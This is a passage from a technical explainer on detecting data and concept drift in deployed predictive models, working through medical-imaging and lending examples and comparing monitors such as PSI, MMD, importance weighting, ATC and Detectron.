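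They then created artificial drift by filling between 5% and 50% of a current window of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. AUROC stayed stable for most groups. The drift test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% addition to detect patients aged 65 and over, or inpatients. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain this difference in sensitivity, and they warn that such a monitor may protect some groups less well than others.

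Part of the age difference arises because older patients already made up most of the population. Patients aged 18 to 35 made up 6%, so adding 5% raised their share to about 11%. Older patients made up 62%, and adding 30% raised their share to 73%. The detectable change in percentage points was therefore a little over twice as large for older patients, although the added proportion was six times as large. Starting share can't be the whole explanation, because the test detected added inpatients, who were 57% of the population, more easily than added outpatients, who were 19%.

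Sample size mattered as much as the type of patient. When the researchers added male patients, a test on 4,000 images became significant once they had added 40%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The COVID-19 comparison used only 500 images per window, so either that shift was much larger than a change in the share of men or some of the alarms were due to chance. The researchers did not correct the p-values for repeated testing.

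An AUROC averaged over 14 findings can stay level while the network gets worse at one finding and better at another. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual diseases changed more.

### Should hospitals monitor drift when performance looks stable?

Kore and colleagues argue that they should, mainly because the performance figure may be wrong. Labels may arrive late, in which case a drift alarm tells the hospital when to pay for a new evaluation. Labels may also come from a sample that no longer matches the patients. In their example, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, in line with its population, and will not use the model if more than 10% of its alerts are false. It finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% in all. If the population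 changes to 90% women and the sample stays the same, the measured rate is still 9%, but the true rate is about 19%. (The paper prints 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its own counts.)

A third reason applies when software labels cases by reading doctors' reports. If a change in patients also changes how doctors write those reports, the software may label cases differently, and the measured performance can no longer be trusted.

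This last objection applies to their COVID-19 experiment. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and none of the 14 labels was COVID-19. A network could fail to recognise the new disease without any drop in AUROC, provided it still ranked images correctly for the 14 labels. The experiment therefore shows that drift can occur while a particular performance figure stays level, but not that the network was equally useful to doctors during the pandemic or that acting on the alarm would have helped any patient.

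The general argument is sound where labels are late, sampled or automatic, as they are for most deployed models. In those cases, drift is a reason to check the labels. The researchers concede that with timely and perfect labels, drift monitoring adds understanding but not safety. In the example with men and women, the hospital needs to count the men and women among its patients and weight the two error rates accordingly, which doesn't require MMD on images.

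### Cases where drift did accompany harm

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, present stronger evidence for acting on alarms. Their model used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths in hospital within two weeks. They applied MMD to the model's outputs and detected shifts between types of hospital, between age groups, and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. They found that these shifts lowered AUROC, AUPRC (a measure that focuses on the rarer outcome, here death) or both. The changes in blood tests, for instance, lowered AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases.

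A model updated when an alarm went off did better than one updated at fixed intervals or not at all. For this task, the researchers tuned the alarm threshold, the number of cases per test and the amount of recent data, and they expect that other users will need to retune them.

One likely reason for the closer link with harm is that their monitor used the model's outputs, so it ignored changes that did not affect them. Black box shift detection also raised fewer alarms than MMD on harmless shifts in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. But even here, whether the model got worse could depend on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26.

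Average performance can also fall entirely because a model is used on new kinds of cases. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader population. Among the original patients, it stayed near 22. A drift alarm would have been useful, but retraining the model for everyone might have been the wrong response, since its performance had barely changed for the patients it was built for. Davis and colleagues say that hospitals lack guidance on whether to update a model when its inputs change but its performance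 does not.

### What the 91% in the study of ageing models counts

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of a model and a dataset. The combinations came from applying four types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) to 32 datasets, so the figure does not mean that 91% of the models that companies use get worse.

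The datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. Each task was to predict a number. The researchers trained each model on a year of data, then tested it after a randomly chosen delay and divided its squared error by the error at training time. They repeated this for many starting dates and never retrained a model during the delay.

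The study's design limits what can be concluded from the 91% figure. Airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, so many of the combinations resemble each other. The paper also doesn't state how large an increase in error counted as degradation. However, the researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that worked well at first, which should have made degradation less likely.

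Vela and colleagues' comparison of models on the same data is more informative about drift. On one dataset, the linear regression remained accurate for years, while the neural network did well for about a year and then failed abruptly. Since both had the same training and test data, no statistic calculated from the data alone could have predicted both outcomes. They conclude that data drift by itself can't explain a model's failure or serve as the trigger for retraining. However, they didn't test a drift statistic as a trigger, so their evidence shows that one threshold can't suit every model, but not how well a threshold tuned to a particular model would work.

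### When does drift change the best model?

In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) work out mathematically which models a given drift can affect. They distinguish a change in the existing model's loss from a change in which model is best, though people often treat the two as the same event.

The main theorem of Hinder and colleagues concerns models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with squared error as the loss. It assumes a type of model flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. They prove that a single model of this type can remain close to the best in both periods if and only if P(Y|X) stays the same. The "if" part holds because the best prediction for an input x is the probability of the outcome at x, and a flexible model can match that probability for each input separately. A covariate shift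 makes some inputs more common, but it doesn't change the best prediction for any of them. Hinder and colleagues apply the theorem to decision trees and to nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases.

A linear model has to compromise between cases, and the best compromise depends on which cases are common. In one example, there are two inputs between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive when both have the same sign. In the first period, the first input is always negative, so the outcome is positive exactly when the second input is negative, and a straight line separates the outcomes perfectly. In the second period, the first input is always positive, and a model that keeps the old rule gets every case wrong. The best linear model has reversed even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

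Trees can still lose accuracy under data drift. The theorem guarantees that a single tree could do well in both periods, but training on only the first period's data may produce a different tree. Hinder and colleagues changed only P(X) in experiments with eight learning methods on eleven datasets, and accuracy fell significantly in nearly every combination. They created the drift by dividing the space of possible inputs into segments, so the models were probably tested on many cases unlike their training data. This drift is more severe than the lender's, where familiar kinds of applicants only became more or less common.

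Training on data from both periods helped decision trees and nearest-neighbour models most, and did not help the linear models. After a covariate shift, developers can therefore add the new data to the old if their model is flexible, but may have to discard the old data if it is linear.

Hinder and colleagues also prove that a rise in the existing model's error means that retraining would help, provided that the lowest achievable loss has stayed constant and the learning method finds the best model when it has enough data. The lender's shift to 40/30/30 may violate the first condition. If band C applicants are harder for any model to predict, 11.0% could be the lowest error rate achievable on the new population, and retraining would not help. Retraining can also be useful when the error rate has fallen. When applicants shift to 60/30/10, the error rate falls to 8.0%, so error monitoring raises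 no alarm, even if outcomes have become so predictable that a retrained model would reach 6%.

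## Can a model fail while its inputs look unchanged?

It can, if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose the lender's applicants still arrive in the proportions 50/30/20 across bands A, B and C, and their forms look the same as before. But living costs have risen, and many borrowers with moderate debts can no longer keep up their payments. The model still predicts that they will repay, so its error rate in band B rises from 10% to 40%.

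| Band | Share, before and after | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong per 1,000 before | Wrong per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 40% | 30 | 120 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 95 | 185 |

The overall error rate has almost doubled, but PSI is exactly 0 because no band's share has changed. In the previous section, accuracy did not fall even though PSI was 0.71.

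### Why input statistics cannot respond

A better statistic would not help the lender. Consider any monitor that calculates something from the current inputs and raises an alarm for certain results:

1. The monitor's rule determines in advance which windows would set off an alarm. Developers may have used old labels to choose the rule, but it takes no current labels.
2. The probability of an alarm is the probability that the current inputs make up one of those windows.
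3. This probability depends only on how the inputs are distributed. If P(X) is the same as before, so is the probability of an alarm, whatever has happened to P(Y|X).

A test at the 5% level therefore raises an alarm on 5% of windows both before and after the change. Its power to detect pure concept drift equals its false alarm rate, and using a million applications instead of a hundred doesn't increase that power. The argument also covers permutation tests and domain classifiers, because their random shuffles and splits don't involve current outcomes. It covers tests that combine several windows only if any dependence between cases also stays the same.

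Nguyen and colleagues showed this effect with CALD, their method for detecting harmful shifts. On ten datasets, they left the inputs alone and swapped the outcome labels according to a fixed rule. With two classes, for example, every "yes" became a "no". The model's accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, CALD's ROC-AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the researchers had sampled the cases class by class, so the new labels slightly changed which inputs they drew.

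They also tested label shift, which can be nearly as hard to see. When they changed the proportions of the classes, CALD scored at least 0.92 on seven datasets but stayed near its baseline on the bank marketing and hospital readmission datasets. In those two, the inputs typical of each class overlap so much that changing the proportions barely alters P(X).

### Scores, confidence and disagreement between models

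If a model fails while the distribution of its inputs X stays the same, monitoring its scores will not reveal the failure, even though the scores are estimates of the outcome. A fixed model calculates its score f(X) from the inputs alone, so two applicants with identical forms get identical scores whichever year they apply. The distribution of f(X) therefore stays the same as long as the distribution of X does.

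Suppose the lender's model gives default probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20% in the three bands and predicts repayment for everyone. Its average confidence is 0.50 × 95% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.20 × 80% = 90.5%, which was also its accuracy at deployment. After the change in band B, its average confidence is still 90.5%, but its accuracy has fallen to 81.5%. A method that infers the share of defaults from the scores would still give 9.5%, although 18.5% of borrowers now default.

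Some researchers have nevertheless used the model's outputs to look for concept drift. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes detectors that monitor predictions instead of labels, and warns that they are prone to false alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking changes in P(Y|X) indirectly, by monitoring where cases fall relative to the model's decision boundary. This can reduce false alarms because it ignores input changes that don't affect the model's decisions. But a case's position relative to a fixed boundary also depends only on its inputs, so the method can detect concept drift only if the inputs change too.

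Solozobov recommends comparing several models and treats new disagreement between them, without drift in the features, as a sign of possible concept drift or manipulation. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's argument that no statistic calculated from the inputs can respond while P(X) stays the same, because disagreement between fixed models is also a function of the inputs. It could still reveal a new combination of features that PSI misses when calculated for each feature separately. If developers have refitted one of the models on recent labels, the comparison also includes information about current outcomes.

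Fraudsters can deliberately evade drift statistics that track only a model's inputs. If a fraud ring submits loan applications that match the usual mix of honest ones, the share of applicants who never intend to repay can grow without any change in the input distribution, P(X).

### A new definition of the outcome

An authority or a hospital can cause pure concept drift by redefining the outcome, because the people and their inputs stay the same. Suppose a lender trained its model using the 180-day definition of default that the UK banking regulation allows for certain loans, and the model correctly predicts that 20% of band C borrowers will default. The authority then restores the usual 90-day definition. If another 10% of band C borrowers fall between 90 and 180 days behind and then catch up, the default rate under the new rule is 30%. The model still predicts 20%, and no input statistic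 changes.

This failure is easier to prevent than a hidden change in borrowers' behaviour, since the authority announces the new rule. A drift dashboard can't interpret the announcement, so the lender needs someone who knows which definition the training labels used to read it and check whether the new rule changes that definition.

### Does concept drift usually bring data drift with it?

Supporters of input monitoring can reply that pure concept drift is rare. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), drift detection without labels relies on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such detectors can find data drift, with or without concept drift, but cannot find concept drift alone.

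The assumption is plausible for lending. A recession makes familiar kinds of applicants riskier, and it also brings in people who have lost their jobs or need to refinance. Some inputs also reflect earlier outcomes. If the application includes missed payments on other loans, a wave of defaults will eventually show up in the inputs.

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors on eleven real data streams. Only one stream had both known dates of drift and stable periods between them. It contains 52,848 sensor recordings of insects' wingbeats, which its creators arranged so that the temperature in the insect trap jumps five times. The table shows each detector's result with the settings that gave it the best overall score.

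| Detector | What it compares | Drifts missed | Average delay, in cases | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | each feature's distribution | 0 of 5 | 146 | 4,927 |
| CSDDM | distributions within clusters | 0 of 5 | 220 | 2,328 |
| SPLL | likelihood under a model of the reference data | 1 of 5 | 133 | 5,185 |
| UDetect | standard deviations, with control limits | 1 of 5 | 248 | 1,446 |
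| OCDD | share of outliers | 1 of 5 | 340 | 3,348 |
| IBDD | mean squared difference | 2 of 5 | 211 | 2,451 |
| D3 | accuracy of a domain classifier | 3 of 5 | 92 | 20,664 |

Most detectors found most of the drifts. The benchmark counted any alarm before the next drift as a detection, so a detector with frequent false alarms could get credit by luck. But the detection delays are much shorter than the gaps between false alarms, which suggests that most detections were real. D3 had the best overall score because it was fast and rarely raised false alarms, yet it missed three of the five drifts. These figures also overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice, because Lukats and colleagues chose the best settings afterwards, using the known dates of drift.

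This is good evidence that detectors can catch concept drift when it occurs with data drift, but it doesn't show how often the two occur together. Temperature changes how insects beat their wings, so every drift in this stream altered the inputs. Lukats and colleagues also excluded most standard artificial streams, which change only the rule that assigns the labels, because no detector in the study could have responded to them. Instead, they built two artificial streams in which the inputs change at each of 30 drifts, and most detectors missed none of them.

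For the other ten real streams, the team had to use an indirect measure, the accuracy of a classifier that started over after every alarm. Frequent alarms tended to raise this accuracy whether or not they were correct. On the insect data, the indirect measure did not consistently agree with the direct scores.

Measuring the hidden variable can be a partial remedy. In the insect data, that variable was temperature, and a thermometer in the trap would have shown each change directly. Similarly, a lender can monitor interest rates, unemployment and prices along with its application forms. A change that looks like pure concept drift on the forms may then appear as data drift in the larger set of inputs. This works only for causes the lender thinks to measure, and the lender still has to find out whether the change affected repayment.

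### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov's study of label-free monitoring in risk decisions tests the reply on 1.37 million loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans scored the loans from the ten later years. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008, using PSI on the features, PSI on the scores, the entropy of the predictions (their uncertainty), and a KS statistic on the model's confidence.

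Solozobov then created three kinds of artificial drift, which grew stronger over the years:

- noise in three features, such as income, with the labels unchanged
- the same noise, with between 2% and 20% of the labels flipped
- unchanged features, with between 3% and 25% of the labels flipped

When only the labels changed, all four monitors gave the same values as on the original data in every year. When noise was added, their values were the same whether or not the labels were also flipped. These results follow from the design, so Solozobov presents them as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. A companion study of 590,540 online transactions found the same pattern for fraud.

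The second comparison shows that the reply offers little reassurance, because when concept drift comes with data drift, the monitors react only to the data drift. In 2013, PSI on the features was 1.944 whether Solozobov had flipped none of the labels or a fifth of them, so an operator could not use the size of the alarm to tell harmless drift from a serious failure.

The original data, without any artificial drift, are a more realistic test:

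| Year | PSI, features | PSI, scores | Share of loans in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 13% |
| 2010 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 2013 | 1.89 | 1.03 | 16% |
| 2016 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 2017 | 1.68 | 0.82 | 27% |

PSI on the features exceeded the study's alarm threshold of 0.25 from the first year. It doubled between 2009 and 2010 while the default rate stayed at 13%. Between 2013 and 2016 both PSI values fell, but the default rate rose by half. From 2012 on, all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year, so they could give no further warning.

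The default rate is only a rough guide to the model's errors, which the study doesn't report year by year. Defaults can rise because riskier people are borrowing, and the model may predict those defaults correctly. If the data contain only settled loans, the recent default rates may also be too high, as explained earlier. The study therefore can't show how much of the rise in defaults was due to concept drift. Its results do show that data drift and defaults can both increase over a decade even when the size of one isn't a useful guide to the size of the other.

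### Drift inside a small subgroup

A monitor can also miss changes that do appear in the inputs. Suppose 2% of applicants are recent graduates, and the incomes of half of them rise above a level that none of them used to reach. The gap in the KS test is at most 0.5 among the graduates, but only 0.01 among all applicants. With 1,000 current and 10,000 reference cases, the threshold for detection is about 0.045, so the test will almost certainly miss the change. If the lender tests the graduates separately, it has only 20 current and 200 reference cases. This raises the threshold to about 0.32, but the test will still detect a gap of 0.5 most of the time.

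Even when every label is available, monitoring a model's errors can miss a failure in a small subgroup. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup of artificial loan applications. They tested four common detectors that monitor the model's errors and receive every label immediately. The detectors worked almost perfectly when the subgroup made up about 10% or more of the data, but none was satisfactory for smaller subgroups. In one example, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup that made up 2% of the data, while overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. An input monitor would have missed the change at any subgroup size, because the applications stayed the same.

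Analyzing each subgroup separately helps. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that its method, DriftInspector, outperformed overall detectors when the affected subgroup was small. On one dataset, two of the overall detectors missed fewer drifts but raised far more false alarms. Separate analysis also requires more tests. With 50 subgroups and 50 features, the lender has to correct for 2,500 tests a day. It may do better to test only a few subgroups, chosen in advance because errors there would be most serious.

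### Changes that cancel within a window

Opposite changes within a window can cancel out. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) work out exactly which changes go undetected this way. They assume unlimited data and a statistic that detects any difference between two distributions, so only the choice of windows can cause a change to be missed.

Let f(t) be the share of cases of some kind at time t, for example the share of applicants in band C. A monitor misses the drift if, for every kind of case, the average of f over the current window equals its average over the reference window each time the monitor compares them. What this allows depends on the reference:

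- **Two neighbouring windows of length L, both moving forward.** The monitor misses any change that repeats with period L, so that f(t) = f(t + L). Each window then contains one full cycle.
- **A fixed reference and a moving window of length L.** The monitor misses a cycle of length L that begins after the reference period, if its average equals the reference average.
- **A reference that grows over time.** The monitor misses any changes within the initial reference period, if the share afterwards stays constant at that period's average.

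These results apply to monitors that update after every case. A monitor that works in separate blocks, such as calendar months, can miss any change that averages out within a block.

Hinder and colleagues checked the theory with an MMD test on artificial streams of 1,000 cases, and its predictions held in all but one of the combinations they tested. A monitor with two moving windows of 100 cases missed a cycle of 100 cases. The smallest p-value anywhere in the stream was at least 0.27 in about 90% of the runs. A monitor with a fixed reference of 100 cases also missed the cycle, but monitors with a fixed reference of 150 cases or a growing reference detected it.

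This blind spot matters less for a model's average accuracy than for finding faults. If the month's overall mix of inputs matches the reference mix and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the month's average error rate is also unchanged, because the good days offset the bad ones. But a sensor that reads too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon could go unnoticed.

The effect also explains why whole-week windows remove a weekly cycle. Hinder and colleagues used this to look for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings in two moving windows. The monitor flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly the leak when they were one week long.

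A second monitor with a different window length catches most of the drift that the first one misses. With moving windows of five and seven days, a pattern escapes both monitors only if it repeats with both periods, which means it must repeat daily or faster. Hinder and colleagues suspect that such hidden streams are numerically unstable, so apart from calendar cycles they are unlikely to arise by accident. An attacker who knows the window length could still construct one.

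### Slow drift against a moving reference

Hinder and colleagues' theory implies that, with unlimited data, comparing two moving windows would detect a steady drift however slow it was. With real data, the monthly change can be too small to distinguish from chance. If band C's share rises steadily from 20% to 30% over 20 months, consecutive months differ by only half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a single comparison, the lender would need about 100,000 applications a month, compared with about 140 to detect the full ten-point rise against the original share.

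Moving references are nevertheless common. Five of the ten detectors that Lukats and colleagues describe use a reference window that moves along with the current window. Fixed references have a problem too, because many detectors discard their data after an alarm and collect a new reference. If the drift is still under way, the new reference comes from the middle of it, and if developers refit the model then, it is soon out of date again.

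Little is known about how well detectors handle slow drift. The benchmark's measures of delay and missed drifts require the change to happen at a definite moment, and Lukats and colleagues found no established way to match an alarm with a drift that lasts for thousands of cases. They therefore scored detectors directly only on sudden changes, which several of the detectors' developers describe as the easier case.

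## Can the loss of accuracy be estimated before labels arrive?

The loss of accuracy can be estimated before labels arrive if the operator assumes something about how outcomes now depend on inputs. Performance estimation calculates a model's likely accuracy on current data from old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. Only current labels can confirm the assumption, so a precise-looking estimate can still be far off.

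### Importance weighting

When the lender's applicants have shifted from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 across bands A, B and C, the held-out cases contain too many people from band A and too few from band C. Importance weighting corrects the mix by counting each band A case as less than one case and each band C case as more than one. Let p(x) be the share of reference cases with inputs x, q(x) the share of cases in the current window with those inputs, and e(x) the model's error rate on them.

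1. The current error rate is the sum of q(x) × e(x) over all inputs.
2. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same. The model doesn't change either, so e(x) keeps its old value.
3. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x).
4. This is an average over the reference cases, in which each case has a weight of q(x) / p(x). Those cases have labels, so the lender can compute it.

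| Band | Reference share | Current share | Weight | Wrong per 1,000, old mix | Wrong per 1,000, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 95 | 110 |

The estimated error rate is 11.0%, up from 9.5%, and the lender has it on the day the forms arrive.

With many features, an analyst can't count the share of cases in every combination of values, but can get the weights from a domain classifier. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new cases and gives a case probability c of being new, the weight is c / (1 − c). In band C, 30 of every 50 training cases are new, so c is 0.6 and the weight is again 1.5.

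The formula cannot estimate the error for applicants without a counterpart in the reference data. Suppose 10% of current applicants owe more than any earlier applicant did, and the shares are now 40/30/20 in the old bands and 10% in a new band D. The weight for band D would be 0.10 / 0, which is undefined. The old bands contribute 0.40 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 20% = 9.0 points of error, and band D may add anything from 0 to 10 points. Software that averages over the old cases will report 9.0%, which looks like an improvement. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore make the method conditional on every kind of current case also occurring in the reference data, a condition that a broken data pipeline can suddenly violate.

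A few old cases in band D hardly help. If 5 of 5,000 held-out applicants belong to it, each of the five represents 2% of current applicants, and one more wrong prediction among them raises the estimated error rate by two percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a case's weight, measures the loss of precision. For the shift to 40/30/30, it is 93% of the original sample. With the five applicants in band D, it drops from 5,000 to about 460.

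The weights must also be calculated from every input that affects the errors. If band C applicants used to owe 45% of their income and now owe 70%, weights calculated from the bands alone leave the estimate unchanged, even though the model may now do worse in band C.

### One set of data, three error rates

Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so the weights are ratios of outcome shares instead, q(y) / p(y). The clinic from the earlier flu example can use this version of the method. Its model flags every patient with a fever, so it misses 20% of flu patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In October, with 5% flu, the error rate was 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%. In January, 24% of patients have a fever. If label shift explains that figure, the share with flu is 20% and the error rate is 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 10% = 12.0%.

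But suppose the extra feverish patients come from a neighbouring clinic and are as likely to have flu as feverish patients were in October. This is covariate shift, and weighting the October error rates for patients with and without a fever by their current shares gives an estimated error rate of 17.8%. If another virus is causing the extra fevers, neither assumption holds.

| What changed by January | Patients with a fever | Patients with flu | Model's error rate | Error rate of flagging nobody |
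|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu spread (label shift) | 24% | 20% | 12.0% | 20% |
| More feverish patients came (covariate shift) | 24% | 8% | 17.8% | 8% |
| Another virus spread | 24% | 5% | 21.0% | 5% |

The clinic has the same data in all three cases: labelled patients from October and a 24% fever rate in January. Any calculation on those data gives the same answer each time, so it is wrong in at least two of the cases, and more patients won't help. Without any assumption, the error rate could be anywhere from 0%, if exactly the feverish patients had flu, to 100%, if exactly the others did. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from two overlapping bell curves and prove that the covariate-shift and label-shift formulas give different errors for every classifier, although the observable data are identical.

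They show that an operator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the data and the assumptions together leave just one possible P(Y|X). They conclude that identifying the accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best predictor. The table shows why. The clinic's model and the rule "flag nobody" differ only on the 24% of patients with a fever, so if the clinic knew both error rates, it would know which rule is better and could work out how common flu is among feverish patients. In the first row, the model is right on 8 more patients in every 100 than the other rule. Among the 24 with a fever, patients with flu must therefore outnumber those without by 8, which makes 16 with flu and 8 without. These counts give P(Y|X) for feverish patients, which nobody can learn without labels.

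Researchers had earlier proved similar limits for domain adaptation, which is training a model for a new population with labels only from the old one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are close, that some available model does well on both populations, and that P(Y|X) is unchanged, which is known as covariate shift. It proves that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success, so covariate shift alone is not enough. Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even then the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those data can be unlabelled cases from the new population, which are easy to collect.

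A related theorem sets an upper limit on the new error rate. Leaving out terms for sampling error, the version in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), from a course at Columbia, sets this limit at the sum of the old error rate, the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and the average change in P(Y|X). If the lender's applicants shift to 40/30/30 and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the error rate can rise by at most 10 points, the same limit as before. When living costs rose for band B, the distance was zero, but the chance of default rose by 30 points for 30% of applicants. That is an average of 9 points across all applicants, which accounts for the whole rise in the error rate from 9.5% to 18.5%. The lender can estimate the distance from application forms, but not the average change in P(Y|X).

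### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence in its predictions. This works if the model is calibrated on the current data, meaning, for example, that it is right on 90% of the cases in which it is 90% confident. If the lender's model is 95%, 90% and 80% confident in the three bands, its average confidence after the shift to 40/30/30 is 89.0%, which again implies an error rate of 11.0%.

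Calibration on average is not enough to estimate accuracy after a shift. If a model were 90.5% confident about every applicant, its average confidence would match its accuracy on the reference data, but the error rate estimated from that confidence would stay at 9.5% after any shift. Neural networks also tend to remain confident on unfamiliar inputs, so their average confidence usually overstates their accuracy.

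Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts cases below a threshold instead of averaging:

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out labelled cases from the reference period.
2. Give each of these cases a confidence score. This can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few classes.
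3. Choose the threshold so that the share of held-out cases below it equals the error rate.
4. Report the share of current cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the lender's model was wrong on 95 of 1,000 held-out applicants, and its 95 least confident predictions were those with a confidence below 78%. If 70 of 500 current applicants fall below 78%, ATC gives an estimated error rate of 14%. Some of the predictions below 78% can be correct, because only their number has to match the number of errors. ATC assumes that the two numbers still match on current data. After the change in band B they don't, and ATC still gives 9.5%, as average confidence does.

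Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for ATC with negative entropy and for two older methods. One is average confidence. The other trains two models of the same kind from different random starting points and takes how often they disagree as the error rate.

| Data and type of change | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
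|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial alterations | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural changes | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

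ATC did best in every row, but its estimates were far off for new subgroups, for example when a model trained to recognise a class of animals from some breeds or species is used on others. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points is little use to an operator who acts when accuracy falls by five. Labelled examples of other changes did not solve the problem. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues used labels from altered images of familiar subgroups to adjust an estimate based on the change in average confidence. This reduced its error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still more than ATC's 10.2 without any adjustment.

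All these figures come from models that the researchers had recalibrated with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen using held-out labelled data, before turning them into probabilities. On the satellite images, recalibration reduced the error of average confidence from 33.5 to 12.8 points. It reduced ATC's error only from 3.0 to 2.7, because ATC needs the scores to rank cases sensibly but does not use their absolute size. On artificially altered ImageNet photographs, recalibration increased ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points. With only two classes, as in lending, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so ATC gives the same result with or without it.

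There is no general theory of when ATC works. Garg and colleagues prove that it is correct in a simple model with two features, where one always reveals the class, the other is only correlated with it, and nothing changes except the strength of that correlation. If the range of the reliable feature also narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Detectron: models that disagree on purpose

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ask how freely another model could contradict the deployed one on the new cases. If the old data settle the right answers for the new cases, a second model that fits the old data equally well has little room to disagree. If it can disagree on many new cases without losing accuracy on the old ones, the old data offer no good reason to trust the deployed model there. Their test, Detectron, works as follows:

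1. Train a new model of the same type to predict the old labels correctly and to contradict the deployed model on the current window.
2. Set aside the current cases on which it disagrees, and train another model to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Repeat this for up to five models.
3. Record the share of current cases on which at least one of these models disagreed.
4. Do the same with unseen reference cases in place of the current window, 100 times, to find out how much disagreement to expect without a shift.
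5. Raise an alarm if the current share exceeds 95% of those results.

The training loss adds the usual penalty for errors on old labels to a second penalty, which applies when the new model gives low probability to the classes that the deployed model did not choose. Each current case counts for only λ = 1/(n + 1) in the second penalty, where n is the number of current cases. With 50 cases, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more old case right, so accuracy on old data takes priority over disagreement. Ginsberg and colleagues also stop training if accuracy on unseen reference cases falls by more than 5%. Without such limits, the new models eventually learn to disagree with the deployed model on every case, whether or not the data have shifted.

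They prove that a higher rate of disagreement on current cases implies covariate shift, but the proof requires cases that the disagreeing models did not see in training. Holding cases back would shrink an already small sample, so the practical test trains the models and measures their disagreement on the same cases. It relies on the 100 repetitions in step 4 to control false alarms.

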